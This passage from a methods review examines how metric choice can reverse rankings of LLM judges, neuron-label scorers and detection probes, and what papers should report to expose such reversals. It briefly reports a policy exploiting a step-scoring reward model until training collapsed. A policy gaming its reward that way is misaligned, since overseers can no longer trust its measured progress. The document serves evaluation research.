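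Neither result guarantees that a process reward model will work for training. Liu and colleagues report that these models often choose better solutions than reward models that score whole responses, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. In one mathematics experiment they cite, training on step scores alone led the policy to exploit the reward model until training collapsed.

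## What papers should report to expose a reversal

A reader can tell whether another metric would reverse a result only if the paper reports enough to calculate that metric. Four groups have proposed what papers should report, two for judges and two for neuron labels. The groups were mostly addressing other problems, such as inflated scores and unstable runs, so each proposal would expose some reversals and miss others.

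### A protocol for judges

Norman and colleagues call their proposal the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. Before deploying a judge, a team should:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the headline.
2. Show the judge every pair in both orders, and report how far the share of wins for position A is from one half.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0 (the least random setting), with caching switched off so that each run is fresh.
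4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on objectively correct answers.
5. If agreement between repeated runs is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Showing both orders in three runs takes six verdicts per pair instead of one, or about 16,400 verdicts for MT-Bench and JudgeBench together.

Of the protocol's parts, reporting kappa next to raw agreement bears most directly on reversals, because it lets readers see whether the two metrics rank judges differently. But the protocol doesn't require a count of ties, so a team could follow it exactly and still confuse the effect of ties with the effect of chance correction, as apparently happened with the MT-Bench figures. Making kappa the headline metric is also a problem on very skewed safety data, where a single verdict can determine its value.

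The position bias figure can hide a lot of inconsistency. Suppose there are no ties, and the judge picks position A in both orders on a share $a$ of the pairs and position B in both orders on a share $b$. Then

$$\text{position bias} = \frac{|a-b|}{2}, \qquad \text{share of verdicts that change with the order} = a+b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 20%, the bias is zero, even though swapping the responses changes the verdict on 40% of pairs. Even when every change favors the same position, a bias just under the limit of 0.10 means that almost 20% of verdicts depend on the order. Norman and colleagues also measured the share of changed verdicts, which reached 38% for GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, but they left this measure out of the protocol.

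### Two checks for neuron labels

In the Stability Check from van der Ben and colleagues, a researcher repeats an evaluation of labels while varying one arbitrary choice, by default the random draw of examples. The researcher then calculates the intraclass correlation (ICC) of the features' scores across runs and the overlap between the top-ranked features. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the overlap should be at least twice the chance level. If a metric fails either test, van der Ben and colleagues advise against using it to compare papers that used different methods, or at least advise great caution. Checking only whether the labels stay similar takes fewer resources but doesn't work, because the labels barely changed even when the scores did.

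None of the four metrics studied reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model. The overlap test is much easier to pass. Two top-ten lists can overlap at twice the chance level while sharing less than one feature on average, so lists with almost nothing in common can still count as stable. Papers should report the number of shared features as well as the multiple of chance.

Both figures track individual features, so neither directly tests whether one autoencoder design is better than another. To test that, a researcher could score both designs on the same five draws and report how often each design scores higher on each metric. This would take five scoring runs per design and would show whether a reversal between simulation and detection is consistent or an accident of one draw.

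van der Ben and colleagues also propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five fields:

- the corpus, with its name, size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the name and version of the model that wrote the labels
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist has no field for the model that scores the labels, although the paper acknowledges that this model can affect scores and held it fixed in its own experiments. The checklist also has no field for the non-activating examples. This is a serious gap because a study could complete all five fields without revealing that it used too few of these examples to detect an overly broad label.

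### Scores that need no label

Chen recommends reporting the scorer's result beside the best result from a set of simple rules that ignore the label, such as "yes if the centre token is marked". Researchers should choose the rules in advance and apply them to the same items. On this view, a score is evidence about the label only if it beats all the rules and falls to their level or below when the labels are shuffled among features.

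An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows why papers should report baseline scores alongside the model's score. When the model predicted activations on stored snippets, its mean correlation was 0.386, but a rule that always picked the centre token got 0.720. On natural text cut at random points, the model's correlation fell to 0.194, but the best fixed position got only 0.015, and the model got 0.019 when the labels were shuffled. A reader who saw only 0.386 and 0.194 would think the first result was stronger, although the second is much better evidence that the model used the labels. The snippets are a poor test of this, so losing to the centre-token rule there doesn't show that the model ignored the labels.

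The rules add almost no work, and the shuffled control adds one scoring run. The control is worth running because nobody can list every possible cue in advance. If a scorer relies on a cue unrelated to the label, its score should stay high after the shuffling, even if the researcher never thought of that cue.

Judges and probes need similar baselines. A pairwise judge could be compared with always choosing the first response or always choosing the longer one. For a probe that detects failed agent runs, a good first baseline is to predict failure from the number of steps in the run.

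### Better human ratings

The fourth proposal concerns the human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the first version of their study of ambiguous ratings, recommends adding an answer for ambiguous items, such as "maybe", or letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. If only forced choices are available, it recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the human and judge shares from their midpoint, so swapping the two shares doesn't change the result.

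They also recommend collecting several ratings per item. In their simulations, going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than switching the agreement metric did. One rating worked as well as three when the rating form had a proper answer option for ambiguous items. A team with a limited budget should therefore probably improve its rating form before working on the choice of metric.

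New ratings are expensive, but a paper can also show how much its conclusion depends on ambiguity in the ratings it already has. In a test on toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues varied their assumption about how often raters who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet always ranked first by raw agreement. When the assumed rate was 20% or less, it was also the best of the five judges for filtering comments. At 30%, it made the same decisions as people on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. Reporting results across this range shows readers which assumptions would change the choice of judge.

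### The full table of counts

None of these proposals includes the full table of counts at the threshold used, which is the easiest useful thing to report. For a yes-or-no judge, the table has four numbers. From Judge A's four counts, a reader can calculate accuracy, recall, precision, balanced accuracy, F1, kappa, the Matthews correlation, PABAK and AC1. The reader can also swap which side counts as the truth, weight missed violations differently, or estimate the results at another prevalence. For example, if 1% of responses were violations and Judge A's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 5% instead of 32%.

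Two summary coefficients are a poor substitute. Li and colleagues cite a healthcare judge with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and offer the gap as an example of what happens when one rating dominates. Solving the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa} = \frac{0.80-0.59}{1-0.59} \approx 0.51$$

Two equally common ratings would give 0.50, so if the judge used only two ratings, there is no sign that either one dominated. If it used four or five, one of them may well have. Readers could tell from the counts of each rating.

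Counts also allow a reader to check whether a reversal could be noise. Judge A and Judge B rated the same 1,000 responses, so the uncertainty in the difference between them depends on how often they made the same mistakes. Separate tables for the two judges don't reveal this, but they do set limits on it. Assuming that the responses are independent, these are the approximate 95% margins at the two extremes:

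| Metric | Leader | Size of lead | Margin if errors overlap as much as possible | Margin if errors overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Judge B | 0.05 | ±0.02 | ±0.03 |
| F1 | Judge B | 0.02 | ±0.06 | ±0.11 |
| Balanced accuracy | Judge A | 0.06 | ±0.04 | ±0.09 |

Judge B is clearly ahead on accuracy. Its lead on F1 could easily be chance, so F1 and balanced accuracy conflict on these 1,000 responses but might not on another sample. The conflict between accuracy and balanced accuracy is reliable only if the judges made mostly the same mistakes. A joint table counting each combination of verdicts, for violations and for harmless responses, would show whether they did, using eight numbers instead of four per judge.

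### What the counts leave hidden

A table of counts describes one threshold, so readers can't use it to calculate AUROC or see how a probe would perform with fewer false alarms. This matters a lot for detectors like the falsification probe, whose recall tripled between false positive rates of 1% and 2%. If a paper publishes every item's score and label, readers can calculate these results themselves, compare candidates item by item, and look at subgroups.

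Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts for about 541,000 judgments, and the judges' explanations, so that readers can apply their own metrics. Safety teams often can't publish harmful prompts or private conversations, but they could usually publish each item's number, score and label without the text.

The file has to include each expert's rating, because per-item results are still not enough if the paper has merged the human ratings. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. A reader with only the merged reference labels could calculate just one of these figures.

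Details about the test items, however complete, can't show how those items differ from the ones the system will handle in use. In another case from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when it checked concepts that researchers had altered. Full counts from the ordinary set would not have revealed this drop.

This table lists the smallest disclosure that would expose each kind of failure:

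| Failure | Smallest useful disclosure | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One class is rare | Full counts, plus the prevalence expected in use | None for the counts; a labelled sample of real traffic if the prevalence is unknown |
| Ties or unusable answers are missing | Counts that include ties and missing verdicts | None |
| The threshold suits the result | How and on what data the authors set it, plus every item's score and label | A data file |
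| The choice of items is unusual | Source and selection rule for positives and negatives, plus results from several draws | One scoring run per draw |
| A rule with no real information scores well | The best such rule on the same items, plus a shuffled control | Little for the rule; one scoring run for the control |
| Items have several reasonable answers | Every rater's answer, with an option for ambiguous items | Two or more extra ratings per item |
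| The lead is too small to trust | An interval for the difference between candidates | None with per-item results |
| The metric doesn't fit the decision | The decision, the relative cost of each error and the primary metric | A few sentences; training runs for reward models |

The existing proposals cover this list unevenly. The judge protocol partly addresses rare classes and the choice of items, the Stability Check addresses draws, the label-free rules address uninformative baselines, and the advice on ratings addresses ambiguity and decisions. None requires authors to report the number of ties or explain how they set a threshold, although both disclosures take almost no effort.

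Reward models are the hardest case because two with about the same accuracy can train very different policies. Publishing the scores a reward model gives to samples from the policy requires no training and would at least reveal low reward variance, but it wouldn't show what a policy will learn to exploit.

### Naming a primary metric in advance

If papers report many metrics, authors can emphasize whichever one favors their method. The developers of Judge A and Judge B could each truthfully claim a win. Publishing the counts doesn't create this temptation, since the authors already have them, but if a paper reports six metrics without saying which takes priority, its authors can still choose which one to highlight in the abstract.

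The best approach is for researchers to name one primary metric before seeing the results and to justify it by the decision it will inform. For example, a team could write that it will use a judge to compare models with violation rates near 2%, so it will choose the judge with the highest Matthews correlation at that prevalence.

Chen is a good example because the reader can see both that the metrics disagree and which one Chen had meant to rely on. After a pilot on 40 neurons, and before comparing Jev with GPT-4 on all 400, Chen fixed the main test and the wording for each possible outcome. Jev won on the main measure, Pearson correlation. When Jev used a coarser four-level scale, GPT-4 was significantly ahead on rank correlation, by 0.016, and the paper reports this as an adverse outcome it had defined in advance.

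Advance predictions help expose a reversal only if they address whether the choice of metric changes the ranking. Norman and colleagues listed seven predictions before running the newest models. Three turned out to be wrong, which is a good sign that the predictions weren't written to fit the results, but none of the seven was about whether kappa and raw agreement would rank the judges differently.

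Naming a metric in advance protects less against a biased choice when the data are already public, because anyone with the published verdicts can work out which metric favors a particular judge before preregistering it. Readers can still assess the stated reason for the choice and, if it is a bad one, use the counts to calculate a better metric.

Papers should report a secondary metric that can rank judges differently from the primary one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that if neither of two agreement measures is an increasing function of the other, the two give opposite rankings for some judges and human ratings. Reporting IoU alongside F1 adds nothing, because IoU is an increasing function of F1 and ranks judges in the same order. Recall and the false positive rate, reported separately, are more useful than another combined score.

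### What judge papers report now

There is little systematic evidence on how often papers make these disclosures. Guerdan and colleagues list 20 earlier works under the categorical metrics used to validate judges. Fourteen appear under raw agreement and seven under a chance-corrected measure, with only one under both. The list isn't a random sample, and some of these works may report a second metric that it omits. Still, it suggests that readers can rarely compare raw and corrected agreement directly.

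Li and colleagues' healthcare review has a more systematic sample of 134 studies. To compare judges with experts, they used 13 studies that reported agreement rates, 10 that reported kappa and 13 that reported correlations. So at most 36 of the 134 studies contributed a figure, though others used measures that the comparison left out, such as F1 or win rates. Li and colleagues also warn that some papers describe their validation samples and human reference standards incompletely, but they don't say how many.

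### Reporting standards in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for longer. STARD, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic tests, first appeared in 2003. The 30 items in its 2015 version include the cross-tabulation of test results against the reference standard, confidence intervals, and the handling of indeterminate and missing results. Under STARD, authors should also explain their cut-offs and say whether they set them in advance. These items cover rare classes, ties and thresholds better than any of the four AI proposals.

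STARD also covers the test's intended use and whether the people reading the test knew the reference result. The second item is the closest medical equivalent to a label score that someone could get from the layout of the test items, but STARD has nothing like a shuffled-label control.

GRRAS, a 2011 guideline for studies of reliability and agreement, has 15 items. It covers how researchers sampled the subjects and raters, whether the raters worked independently, and how uncertain the estimates are. Judge papers often describe the rated items in detail but say much less about the raters. In *Metrics reloaded*, researchers first write a structured description of the problem, including class imbalance and whether some errors are worse than others, and then use it to select metrics. This makes it harder to choose a metric first and justify it later.

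Standards like these seem to improve reporting slowly. Korevaar and colleagues (2015), in *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, counted how many of the 25 items in the original STARD appeared in papers from leading journals. The average rose from about 12 in 2000, before the standard existed, to about 14 in 2004 and 15 in 2012. Nine years after STARD appeared, a typical paper still left out about ten items. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in publishing may explain part of the rise.

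The AI proposals date from 2025 and 2026, so there has been little time to measure their effect. If they follow the same course, voluntary checklists will bring partial improvement over a decade, which is very slow for a field that replaces its judges every few months. Reviewers could enforce a rule requiring one table of counts much more easily than a list of 25 items.
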